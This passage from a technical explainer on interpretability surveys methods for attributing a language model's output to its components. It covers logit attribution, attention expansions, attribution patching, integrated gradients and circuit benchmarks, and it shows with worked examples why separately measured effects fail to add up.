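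The models without normalisation also show that some neurons affect the output through the scale. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, which write large vectors that shift all logits about equally. Such a neuron contributes almost nothing to any logit difference, but it changes the scale, much as component B does. In GPT-2 medium, replacing the activation of any of the top three confidence neurons with its average raised the model's loss. The same replacement had no effect in the version without normalisation.

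An attribution in one of these models is exact for that model, but the model differs slightly from the original. The modified GPT-2 small had a loss 0.07 higher than the control's on its fine-tuning text, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The modified models are also overconfident, and unlike the originals, they don't produce an unusually long vector for the first token of a text. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using them as stand-ins for the originals.

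### Holding attention fixed

Direct logit attribution covers only the components that write to the final residual stream. To find what produced those components' outputs, a researcher has to trace the contributions back through the attention heads and MLP layers, which are not linear.

If $A_{qj}$ is the weight that an attention head at position $q$ gives to position $j$, the head writes

$$\text{output at } q = \sum_j A_{qj}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

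Here $W_{OV}$ is the head's fixed matrix for reading and writing information. Once the attention weights are given, the head's output is linear in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues use this in a thought experiment that runs the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. In a transformer with only attention layers, and ignoring normalisation, the second run's logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

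The logits then split into a sum over paths. One path takes a token's embedding straight to the unembedding, others pass through a single head, and others pass through two or more heads in successively later layers. Each path through two heads is a separate term, and its contribution belongs to both heads. The number of longer paths grows quickly with depth, and for two-head paths it grows as the square of the number of layers. Paths that leave the residual stream at different layers also pass through different normalisations, which makes their sizes hard to compare.

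Freezing attention leaves out the effect that heads have on attention weights. This matters in the IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full attention to "Mary" would add 5 to the logit difference and full attention to "John" would subtract 5. If a name mover gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8 and "John" a weight of 0.2, the frozen contributions are +4 and −1, for a total of 3. Suppose also that the weights would be equal without the S-inhibition heads, making the total zero. The whole 3 then depends on those heads' effect on the weights, but the frozen sum attributes none of it to that effect.

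### Attribution graphs

MLP layers need a different treatment because their neurons apply a nonlinear function to their inputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced the MLP layers with a trained substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of artificial units called features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. Only a few features are active at a time. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Even the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model reproduced the model's top prediction on only half of a varied set of test prompts.

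For any single prompt, they make it match exactly. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scales at their values from the original run, and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the real one. Before its threshold, each feature $t$ then computes an exact sum over the earlier features, token embeddings and error terms that feed it:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

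In this formula, $a_s$ is the activation of source $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all linear routes from $s$ to $t$. The terms form the edges of an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the prompt. The attention patterns change with the prompt, and so do the weights of any edges that run through attention.

The total in such a graph would be exact even if the substitute model were poor, because the error terms absorb whatever the features fail to explain. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test it by intervening on the original model. Scores that followed all paths through the graph were better than direct edges alone at predicting how removing a feature affects the output. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

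One layer after an intervention, the predicted and actual changes in the model's internal state pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors compounded from layer to layer. The predictions were far less accurate about the size of the change than about its direction, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation scales are the cause. In their case studies, they held attention fixed during the interventions, so those tests could not reveal errors from freezing it.

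### Attention scores as a sum over pairs

An attribution graph with frozen attention can trace information from one position to another without showing why the model moved it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The original graph for this prompt had a strong edge from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer, but it didn't show how the model chose that option.

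Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by expanding the attention score. Before the softmax turns scores into weights, a head's score for attending from position $q$ to position $k$ is a product of the two residual streams, $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $W_{QK}$ is another fixed matrix. If each stream is a sum of features $f_i$ and $g_j$, plus a bias and an error term that count as further entries in the sums, the product multiplies out:

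$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j$$

Each term belongs to a pair, with one member at the query position, which attends, and one at the key position, which receives attention. Any normalisation before the product must first be made linear, for instance by freezing its scale.

One of their prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". They found that "Mary" on the query side interacts with "token after Mary" on the key side. Separately, "name of an aunt or uncle" interacts with the same feature on the other side. The two cross terms were weak. With invented numbers, the expansion might look like this:

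| Query side | Key side: "token after Mary" | Key side: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | 0 | 2 |

The four terms sum to a score of 5. Removing "Mary" from the query side lowers the score by 3, and so does removing "token after Mary" from the key side. Removing both also lowers it by only 3, because removing either one already eliminates the term they share. The cross-interaction in the attention score is therefore 3 − 6 = −3. For any two features on opposite sides, this interaction is the term in their shared cell with the sign reversed. The effects of features on the same side add, so removing both query-side features lowers the score by 5, exactly the sum of their single effects.

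In the multiple-choice example, the important pairs joined "correct answer" features on the key side with, on the query side, either a constant bias or signs that the model had to give a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option, and they report that the results supported the mechanism.

The expansion is exact only for the attention score. The attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. With one other position, a score of 5 gives a weight of 95% if the other score is 2, but 50% if it is also 5. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms at the other positions but have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. To make the expansion practical, they also stopped using the transcoders, so their attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear.

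Two related works also trace why heads attend where they do. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) identifies features that heads use to communicate in the IOI circuit, and describes redundant paths in more detail than earlier studies did. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses one run and no patching to look for the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular pair of tokens.

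### One graph for heads and MLP layers

Chen and colleagues put attention and MLP layers into a single graph without training a substitute. They argue that both kinds of layer work as a lookup: they compute scores $S$, turn them into selection weights $\varphi(S)$, and use these to take a weighted sum of values $U$. In an attention head, the selection weights are the attention pattern and the values come from the attended positions. In an MLP layer, the selection weights are the neurons' activations and the values are the fixed vectors that the neurons write. If the selection weights are held at their values from the run, the output is a sum over the lookup's entries. If the normalisation scale is also held constant, the scores $S$ are sums over earlier components too.

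The UNPACK algorithm starts from the direct logit attributions and passes the credit backward. At an attention head, it sends credit along three branches to the components that shaped the query, the key and the value. The S-inhibition heads therefore do receive credit for directing the name movers. Across 100 IOI prompts, they always appeared among the heads feeding the name movers' queries, with a median rank of 1.

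The division of credit among the branches is partly a convention. The attention score can be split exactly over everything on the query side or over everything on the key side. Each split accounts for the whole score, so giving full credit for both would count it twice. Chen and colleagues give each of the three branches a third of the credit, but other proportions would also give an exact total.

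UNPACK also does not conserve credit exactly, by design. Suppose a component has a credit of 1 to pass on, and its inputs contributed +10 and −9. Dividing each contribution by their sum, which is 1, gives shares of +10 and −9. These add up to 1, but each is much larger than the original credit, and over many layers the numbers explode. UNPACK limits this growth by making the denominator at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions, which here is 15.2. The shares shrink to 0.66 and −0.59, and they sum to 0.07 instead of 1.

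A small test on 15 prompts favoured the inexact version. The test deleted input tokens in order of credit, and a ranking passed if deleting the highest-ranked tokens first did more damage than deleting them in reverse order. The ranking passed on all the prompts with the limit, but on only 53% without it, which is about what chance would give.

In a larger test on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues removed components from the input of either all later attention layers or all later MLP layers. They picked up to five components per layer to cover the range of scores, for 156 knockouts in all, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between a component's interaction score and the drop in performance was 0.86 for attention layers and 0.90 for MLP layers. Across five model sizes,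 the correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

This is good evidence that the graph's connections reflect real dependence, but it doesn't validate the credit. The interaction scores are unsigned measures of how strongly a component affects later selections, and the algorithm computes them before it assigns any credit. A rank correlation also doesn't test whether the scores add up to the right amount of damage.

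### What an exact sum does not establish

Credit can be large without being specific to the task. Chen and colleagues compared IOI prompts with matched prompts in which no name repeats. The induction head L5H5 supplied 3.0% of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads on IOI prompts, but only 0.25% on the matched ones. The layer-0 head L0H1 supplied 10.8% on IOI prompts and 14.7% on the matched ones. Components in layer 0 get high credit whether or not a name repeats, and Chen and colleagues liken them to a bias term. The sum was equally valid on both sets of prompts, so only comparing them revealed this.

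Direct logit attribution also credits only the last component in a chain. The induction heads' output at the second "John" scores zero, although the S-inhibition heads depend on it.

Components that delete information produce the opposite mismatch. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and heads clear information from the residual stream by reading it and writing its negative. If component P writes +4 towards the answer and a later component R deletes it by writing −4, their attributions of +4 and −4 correctly sum to zero. But removing P changes nothing, because R then has nothing to delete, while removing R raises the logit difference by 4.

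## What does a gradient-based estimate leave out?

Attribution patching estimates a component's effect from the rate at which the logit difference changes with its activation in the intact run, as if that rate stayed constant all the way to the corrupted activation. The rate can change as the component's own activation changes, or as another component's does. Running the actual patch corrects only the error from the component's own change, because it replaces one component at a time.

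### A straight-line estimate

Activation patching takes one run of the model per component, so small components require many runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, treating a neuron at each position as separate. Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching to avoid most of these runs.

Let $\Delta_i = a_i^{\text{corr}} - a_i^{\text{clean}}$ be the change in component $i$'s activation between the clean and corrupted runs, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation in the clean run. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

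$$\text{LD}(\text{clean run with } i \text{ replaced}) \approx \text{LD}(\text{clean run}) + g_i \cdot \Delta_i$$

An effect here is a drop in logit difference, so the estimate is

$$\hat{E}(i) = -\,g_i \cdot \Delta_i$$

Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted activations. One backward pass, which works back from the output to the input, supplies the gradients for all components at once. Nanda estimated that this takes about 30,000 times less compute than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Because the gradient includes every route from the component to the output, the result estimates the total effect. For denoising, the researcher takes the gradient in the corrupted run instead, as Nanda did in the original version.

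An MLP layer's gradient-based score is exactly the sum of its neurons' scores, and the score for all the heads in layer 7 is the sum of the individual heads' scores. Nanda pointed out that the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 can't be added this way, because the later head's change already includes some of the earlier head's effect. Even within a layer, the sum is only a linear estimate of the components' joint effect.

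Researchers often score edges as well, where an edge is the connection from one component's output to a later component's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores an edge by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. By the chain rule, the signed scores of all the edges leaving a component sum to that component's attribution score. *Beyond Patching* (2026) instead sums the absolute values of the scores on a component's edges. This can help find active components, but it gives a high score to a component that helps through one edge and does equal harm through another, even though its estimated total effect is zero.

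### Curvature and cross terms

Suppose a researcher noises two components in the same layer, $i$ and $j$. Carrying the expansion to second order gives

$$E(\{i,j\}) = -g_i \cdot \Delta_i - g_j \cdot \Delta_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_i^\top H_{ii}\Delta_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_j^\top H_{jj}\Delta_j - \Delta_i^\top H_{ij}\Delta_j - \dots$$

The second derivatives in the matrix $H_{ii}$ measure how the gradient for $i$ changes as $i$ itself changes, and those in $H_{ij}$ measure how it changes as $j$ changes. The higher-order terms also divide into those that involve one component and those that involve both.

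| Term | Sum of attribution scores | Sum of single patching effects | Joint patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes, $g_i$ and $g_j$ | included | included | included |
| Curvature, $H_{ii}$ and $H_{jj}$ | missing | included | included |
| Cross term, $H_{ij}$ | missing | missing | included |

Patching $i$ alone sets $\Delta_j$ to zero. The result includes terms of every order in $\Delta_i$ alone, but none that depend on both changes. To second order, the missing term is the cross-interaction of the two components. An estimate could therefore match activation patching exactly for each component individually and still give the wrong total for a set of components.

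### The product of two components

The function $f = xy$ has a cross term but no curvature in either variable alone. Suppose the corrupted values of $(x, y)$ are (0, 0) and the clean values are (1, 1), so the true change in $f$ is 1. The gradient with respect to $x$ is $y$, and with respect to $y$ it is $x$.

| Method | Score for $x$ | Score for $y$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the clean end | 1 | 1 | 2 |
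| Noising one at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient at the corrupted end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising one at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The gradient estimates match patching exactly because $f$ is linear in $x$ when $y$ is fixed. Both methods give scores that sum to 2 from the clean end, because setting either factor to zero makes the product zero. The scores sum to 0 from the corrupted end, because restoring one factor has no effect while the other is still zero.

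When $f = x^2$ and $x$ falls from 1 to 0, the gradient at the clean end is 2, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 2. Actual patching gives the correct drop, 1, and the difference comes entirely from the curvature of $f$.

Depending on what counts as a component, the same computation can make a gradient overestimate one component's effect or make separately patched effects add up to too much. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attention score, which is a query multiplied by a key. Both depend on the same input $X$, with $Q = 4X$ and $K = 5X$. At $X = 3$ the score is 12 × 15 = 180, and at $X = 0$ it is zero. The gradient with respect to $X$ predicts a drop of 360, twice the real one, while patching $X$ to zero gives the correct drop of 180. But if a researcher treats the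 query and key as separate components and patches each in turn, each has an effect of 180, and the sum is again 360.

Integrated gradients avoid the wrong total by averaging the gradient along a straight line between the two ends:

$$\text{IG}_i = -\,\Delta_i \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial a_i}\big(a^{\text{corr}} + t\,(a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{corr}})\big)\, dt$$

For $f = xy$, the gradient at the point $(t, t)$ is $(t, t)$, so each factor's gradient averages 1/2 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. When all the variables move along this line together, their scores sum to the true change in $f$, because the small changes along a path add up to the total change.

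Integrated gradients assigns each component 1/2, but noising $x$ alone still lowers the output by 1. The method divides the joint change among the components, so in a model with interactions, even a fair share can poorly predict the effect of removing one component.

### Saturated attention and other flat gradients

Attention weights come from a softmax, which is nearly flat when one position already has almost all the weight. Suppose a name mover head chooses between two positions, and the score for "Mary" leads by 6. If the corrupted key lowers that score by 8, "Mary" trails by 2, and its attention weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at the clean input, about 0.0025, by the change of 8, which gives a predicted drop of only 0.02. It underestimates the change by a factor of about 45 and could miss a key on which the answer depends.

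Kramár and colleagues correct this in AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching. They recompute the softmax with the patched query or key, and use the gradient only from the attention weights onward:

$$\hat{E}_{\text{QK}} = (A^{\text{clean}} - A^{\text{patched}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial A}$$

$A$ stands for the attention weights. In the example, the estimate uses the real drop of 0.88 instead of 0.02, but it still uses a linear approximation for everything after the attention weights. Doing this for all the queries and keys in the model adds less compute than two forward passes.

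The gradient can also be flat for reasons unrelated to attention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that a gradient near zero produces a low score however much the activation matters. The study measures the log-probability of the right answer, which levels off when the model is confident. On such a prompt, every component's score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking within the prompt doesn't change, but the prompt counts for little in an average over many.

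A more extreme case is when the metric is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the intact model's. This distance is at its minimum, zero, in the intact run, so its gradient there is also zero. Attribution patching would therefore score every component at zero.

Hanna and colleagues address flat gradients with EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution patching (EAP) with integrated gradients. They blend the clean and corrupted input embeddings in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. Five blends were enough in practice. They tested the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI. For each task, they chose a circuit from the edge scores, corrupted every edge outside it, and measured how much task performance remained. The EAP-IG circuits preserved at least as much performance as the EAP circuits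 on all six tasks. Circuits chosen by actual activation patching sometimes did better than both.

The average is only approximate with so few steps. Hanna and colleagues take the gradient at the end of each step, which for $f = xy$ gives 0.6 for each factor and a sum of 1.2. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes it at the middle of each step, which gives the exact 0.5 for each factor with the same number of gradient evaluations. More generally, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the endpoint error but cuts the midpoint error to about a quarter.

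A subtler problem with blending the inputs is that activations deep in the model need not change linearly when the embeddings do. Suppose an internal activation is $h = x^2$, the output is $h^2$, and $x$ runs from 0 to 1. The average gradient with respect to $h$ is 2/3, so $h$ gets a score of 2/3, even though the output's whole change of 1 passes through it. Blending $h$ directly would give 1. A variant of EAP-IG does blend the internal activations, but the compute it needs also grows with the number of layers.

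### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component's total effect can be small because its direct effect and its effect through later components have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of +0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −4.95, the estimated total is +0.05. This is ten times too small, so the component drops far down the ranking.

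AtP\* deals with this through a procedure called GradDrop. For each of the model's $L$ layers in turn, it blocks the gradient from passing through that layer's output and scores every component again. It then combines the absolute values:

$$\hat{c}(i) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{E}_{\ell}(i)\big|$$

where $\hat{E}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer removes its direct effect.

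Suppose the component above is in a 24-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 5. Blocking the component's own layer gives zero, and each of the other 22 estimates is still 0.05. The combined score is (5 + 22 × 0.05)/23, or about 0.27. This is a poor estimate of the true 0.5, but it is five times the original estimate, so the component is more likely to be chosen for a real test. Because the score is always positive and mixes several versions of the model, it can't be used as a term in a sum of effects.

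Kramár and colleagues checked for cancellation in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, on a prompt about which country a city is in. The three neurons that GradDrop most clearly recovered had direct-to-total effect ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. The two high ratios fit cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between different indirect routes.

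They then compared methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by actual patching. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative, including some that patched random groups of components, and AtP\* improved on it. For attention components, most of the improvement came from the query-key correction. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on the next. It also needs a backward pass for every layer. For neurons measured over many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching.

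This is good evidence that the method finds important components, but not much evidence that their scores can be added, because Kramár and colleagues tested the order of the estimates, not how closely their sizes matched the real effects. They also averaged absolute effects over prompts, which discards the sign that a sum would need.

### Two positions with the same value

Suppose an attention head splits its attention equally between two positions with identical value vectors and gives a third almost none. If the score for one of the two falls, the softmax shifts weight to the other, and the head's output hardly changes.

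Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They illustrate it with a head that has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, which give an output of 1.

| Attention scores removed | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| first | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| both | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Each single effect is 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. The gradient has the same problem. Write $s_k$ for the attention weight on position $k$ and $g_k$ for the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The gradient for the attention score $a_j$ is

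$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $z$ is the output. For the first score, the term that compares it with the second position vanishes because the two have the same $g$. The term for the third position vanishes because that position has no weight.

The query-key correction in AtP\* doesn't help here. It recomputes the softmax accurately, but lowering one score changes the two weights by equal and opposite amounts, which cancel when multiplied by equal gradients. Actually patching one score wouldn't help either, because the true effect of changing one score alone is zero. The estimate is missing the cross term between the scores.

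Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), aims for the joint effect instead. It runs the model as usual but changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes each softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the attention more evenly before taking the gradient.
- It treats the normalisation scale as a constant, as direct logit attribution does.
- It halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the input multiply each other, such as a query and a key.

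The temperature change works by giving more weight to positions with different values. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the third position has a weight of 0.3%. Edin and colleagues use a temperature of 2 in the backward pass, which raises that weight to 3.9%. The gradient for the first score depends on the product of the first and third weights, which rises from 0.0017 to 0.019, so the gradient no longer nearly vanishes.

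Halving corrects the estimate in the earlier example from 360 to 180, but it is exact only in special cases. If $X$ falls from 3 to 1 instead of to 0, the real drop is 160, but the halved estimate is 120. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that one component may contribute much more to the query than to the key. If it contributes only to the query, the original gradient was right, and halving makes it wrong.

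Researchers looked for attention self-repair in practice by selecting heavily weighted positions whose gradients were nearly equal. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. In Llama-3.2 1B, temperature-adjusted gradients came closer to the joint effect than ordinary gradients did. These tests show that self-repair is common among cases selected to fit its definition, but not how much of a typical head's behaviour it explains.

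The temperature change also seems to account for only a small part of GIM's success. Edin and colleagues removed each modification in turn and scored input words rather than circuits, because that test takes less compute. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is higher when deleting the top-ranked words harms the prediction more. On the question-answering dataset BoolQ, the full method's average comprehensiveness across five models was 0.66. It fell to 0.47 without the constant normalisation scale and 0.31 without halving, but stayed at 0.66 without the temperature change. The temperature change did slightly improve the BoolQ score on their other measure, which tests whether the top-ranked words are enough to preserve the prediction.

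The joint effect is relevant when an earlier component influences both attention scores, because corrupting that component may lower both. If the component influences only one, GIM assigns importance to a change that would make no difference on its own. Edin and colleagues concede that GIM assumes all the interacting scores change together.

### How close the estimates come

Nanda made the original comparison between attribution and activation patching on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for the outputs of most layers and single heads, and for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention patterns. They disagreed badly for the whole residual stream and for MLP0, the first MLP layer. This roughly fits the Taylor expansion, since a linear approximation is most reliable for small changes and replacing the entire stream is a large one. Backup name movers were an exception among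 the heads. Their response curves strongly between the original and patched activations, but the changes nearly cancel over the full step, so the gradient-based estimate can be large for a head whose measured effect is small.

The agreement is weaker for edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an $R^2$ of 0.27 between estimated and actual edge effects, with a best-fit slope of 0.531, and concludes that the estimates are too large by about a factor of two. However, the low slope may come mostly from scatter, which rescaling all the scores cannot remove. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and for an ordinary least-squares fit, a slope of 0.531 then implies that the two sets of scores have almost the same spread. For the most extreme edge, the study did trace the overestimate to curvature by moving gradually from the clean to the corrupted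 activation.

A newer method, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), gets much closer to activation patching with a single backward pass. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit back from the output under rules designed to preserve its total. The rules hold attention weights and normalisation scales constant and divide the credit for a product equally between its factors. For $f = xy$ they give 1/2 each, the same as integrated gradients. On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, attribution patching's scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. RelP also did better across the seven other models tested, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

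The jump in correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 probably overstates the difference for a typical component, since a few large values can dominate a correlation and MLP0 was already known to be a problem. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all three times too large would still correlate perfectly. Like other methods that freeze attention, RelP leaves out the S-inhibition heads' influence on where the name movers attend.

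### Results on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that tests the circuits a method selects instead of comparing its scores with activation patching. For a circuit $C$, they replace everything outside it with corrupted activations and compute

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component corrupted. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes and report two summaries. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out harmful components such as the negative name movers can outperform the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the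 area between the curve and 1, so overshooting counts as an error and 0 is best.

Edin and colleagues report these CPR scores on the IOI task:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Actual patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.23 | 1.88 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 |

On Qwen-2.5, a single gradient does no better than chance, while averaging the gradient over five blends raises the score to 1.63. Across all eleven model-task combinations, the average score is 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP.

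The hybrid ensemble averages scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and a method that learns which edges to keep. It comes from a 2025 competition on the same benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). On the competition's private test set, it scored 2.43 for GPT-2 small, the best result there. Another entry discarded edges whose scores changed sign between random resamples of the prompts. It did especially well on CMD, scoring 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Qwen-2.5 on the IOI task.

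The gaps are much smaller on CMD. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues measured 0.03 for both EAP and EAP-IG, 0.02 for actual patching and 0.75 for random scores. GIM only matches EAP-IG on this measure. Edin and colleagues suggest this is because their CMD test ranks edges by absolute score, so GIM's advantage may lie in distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones. That would help anyone adding signed scores, but neither measure compares the sum of a circuit's scores with its joint effect.

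*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes the gradient methods as scalable and needing little compute, but dependent on a local linear approximation. The toolkit's slower alternatives include ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps each removal only if the model's performance stays within a set tolerance. Since earlier removals remain in place, each decision reflects some interactions between edges.

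Actual patching has no approximation error for single edges, yet on Qwen-2.5 it produced worse circuits than EAP-IG, with a CMD of 0.49 against 0.02. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for patching because it is so slow, which may explain part of the gap. They point out that patching scores each edge on its own, and that such scores may not predict the effect of changing many edges together.

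## Why can correct single scores give a wrong total?

Activation patching measures the effect of one component without the approximation error of a gradient, but the effects of several components, measured one at a time, may still not sum to their joint effect. One cause is serial overlap, where a later component passes on what an earlier one wrote, so both scores count the same signal. This happens even in a fully linear model. The other cause is non-linear dependence, where one component's contribution changes with the state of another.

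### Serial overlap

Suppose component A writes 1 to the output on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Component B, in a later layer, copies A's value and adds it to the output. The output is A + B, which is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising A lowers the output by 2, because B then copies a zero. Noising B lowers it by 1. Noising both lowers it by 2, but the single effects sum to 3, so the cross-interaction is 2 − 3 = −1.

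The signal reaches the output along two paths, each contributing 1. One goes directly from A to the output, and the other goes from A through B. A's score includes both paths and B's score includes only the second, so adding the scores counts the second path twice and gives 3 instead of 2.

The same thing happens in any linear model. Let $c(p)$ be the contribution of path $p$ from the input to the output, and let $k_S(p)$ be the number of components in the set $S$ that lie on it. Noising a component removes every path that runs through it, so

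$$\sum_{i \in S} E(i) = \sum_p k_S(p)\, c(p) \qquad\text{but}\qquad E(S) = \sum_{p\,:\,k_S(p) \ge 1} c(p)$$

Each affected path contributes once to the joint effect, but it contributes to the sum once for every member of $S$ it passes through. In the IOI circuit, a signal can pass from a previous-token head to an induction head, then to an S-inhibition head and a name mover. If that were a single linear path with an effect of 1, the four single effects would sum to 4, while the joint effect would be 1. Two heads in the same layer can't overlap this way, because no path runs through both.

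The error can also go in the other direction. If B cancels A's output by writing its negative, the path through both contributes −1. The single effects are then 0 for A and −1 for B, the joint effect is 0, and the cross-interaction is +1.

Direct effects avoid the double count. In the copying example, A and B each have a direct effect of 1, and these sum to the joint effect of 2. This works because, by convention, each path counts only towards the last component on it. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, a methods paper from epidemiology, describes the same choice for two intermediate causes in sequence, where an analyst can credit the path through both to either one. In the copying example, A and B would score either 1 and 1 or 2 and 0. Both pairs sum to 2, but only the second gives the correct effect of noising A alone.

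Double counting also occurs in epidemiology. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* simulated an exposure that acts through three intermediate variables, one of which causes another. Adding separate estimates of the effect through each variable counted the later variable's effect twice. When none of the variables caused another, the separate estimates added up to the joint estimate for all three.

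Ordinary patching can leave it unclear how two components, A and B, are connected. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish mediation, where A affects the output only through B, from amplification, where A also affects the output directly and B boosts or cancels A's signal. Patching either component has an effect in both cases. Path patching can tell the two cases apart because A connects directly to the output only in amplification.

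### AND gates and OR gates

Now let A and B be two heads in the same layer, so that neither reads the other. Each is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A later component, C, reads both and is the only one of the three that writes to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda consider C as an AND gate, which writes 1 only if both inputs are 1, and as an OR gate, which writes 1 if at least one is. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the ADDER gate, which writes the sum of its inputs.

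For denoising, the effects below are gains over the corrupted run.

| Structure | Patch | A alone | B alone | Both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | noising | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | denoising | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | noising | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | denoising | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | either | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B copies A, output A + B | either | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Noising either input of an AND gate breaks it, so each input's score equals the whole effect and the scores sum to twice the joint effect. Denoising one input doesn't restore the output while the other is still corrupted, so the denoising scores sum to zero. For an OR gate, the noising scores sum to zero and the denoising scores sum to twice the joint effect. A researcher who only noises will therefore find both inputs of an AND gate but miss both inputs of an OR gate.

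One formula covers every pair of parallel components that are either on or off. Write $x$ and $y$ for their states, and measure the output from its value when both are off:

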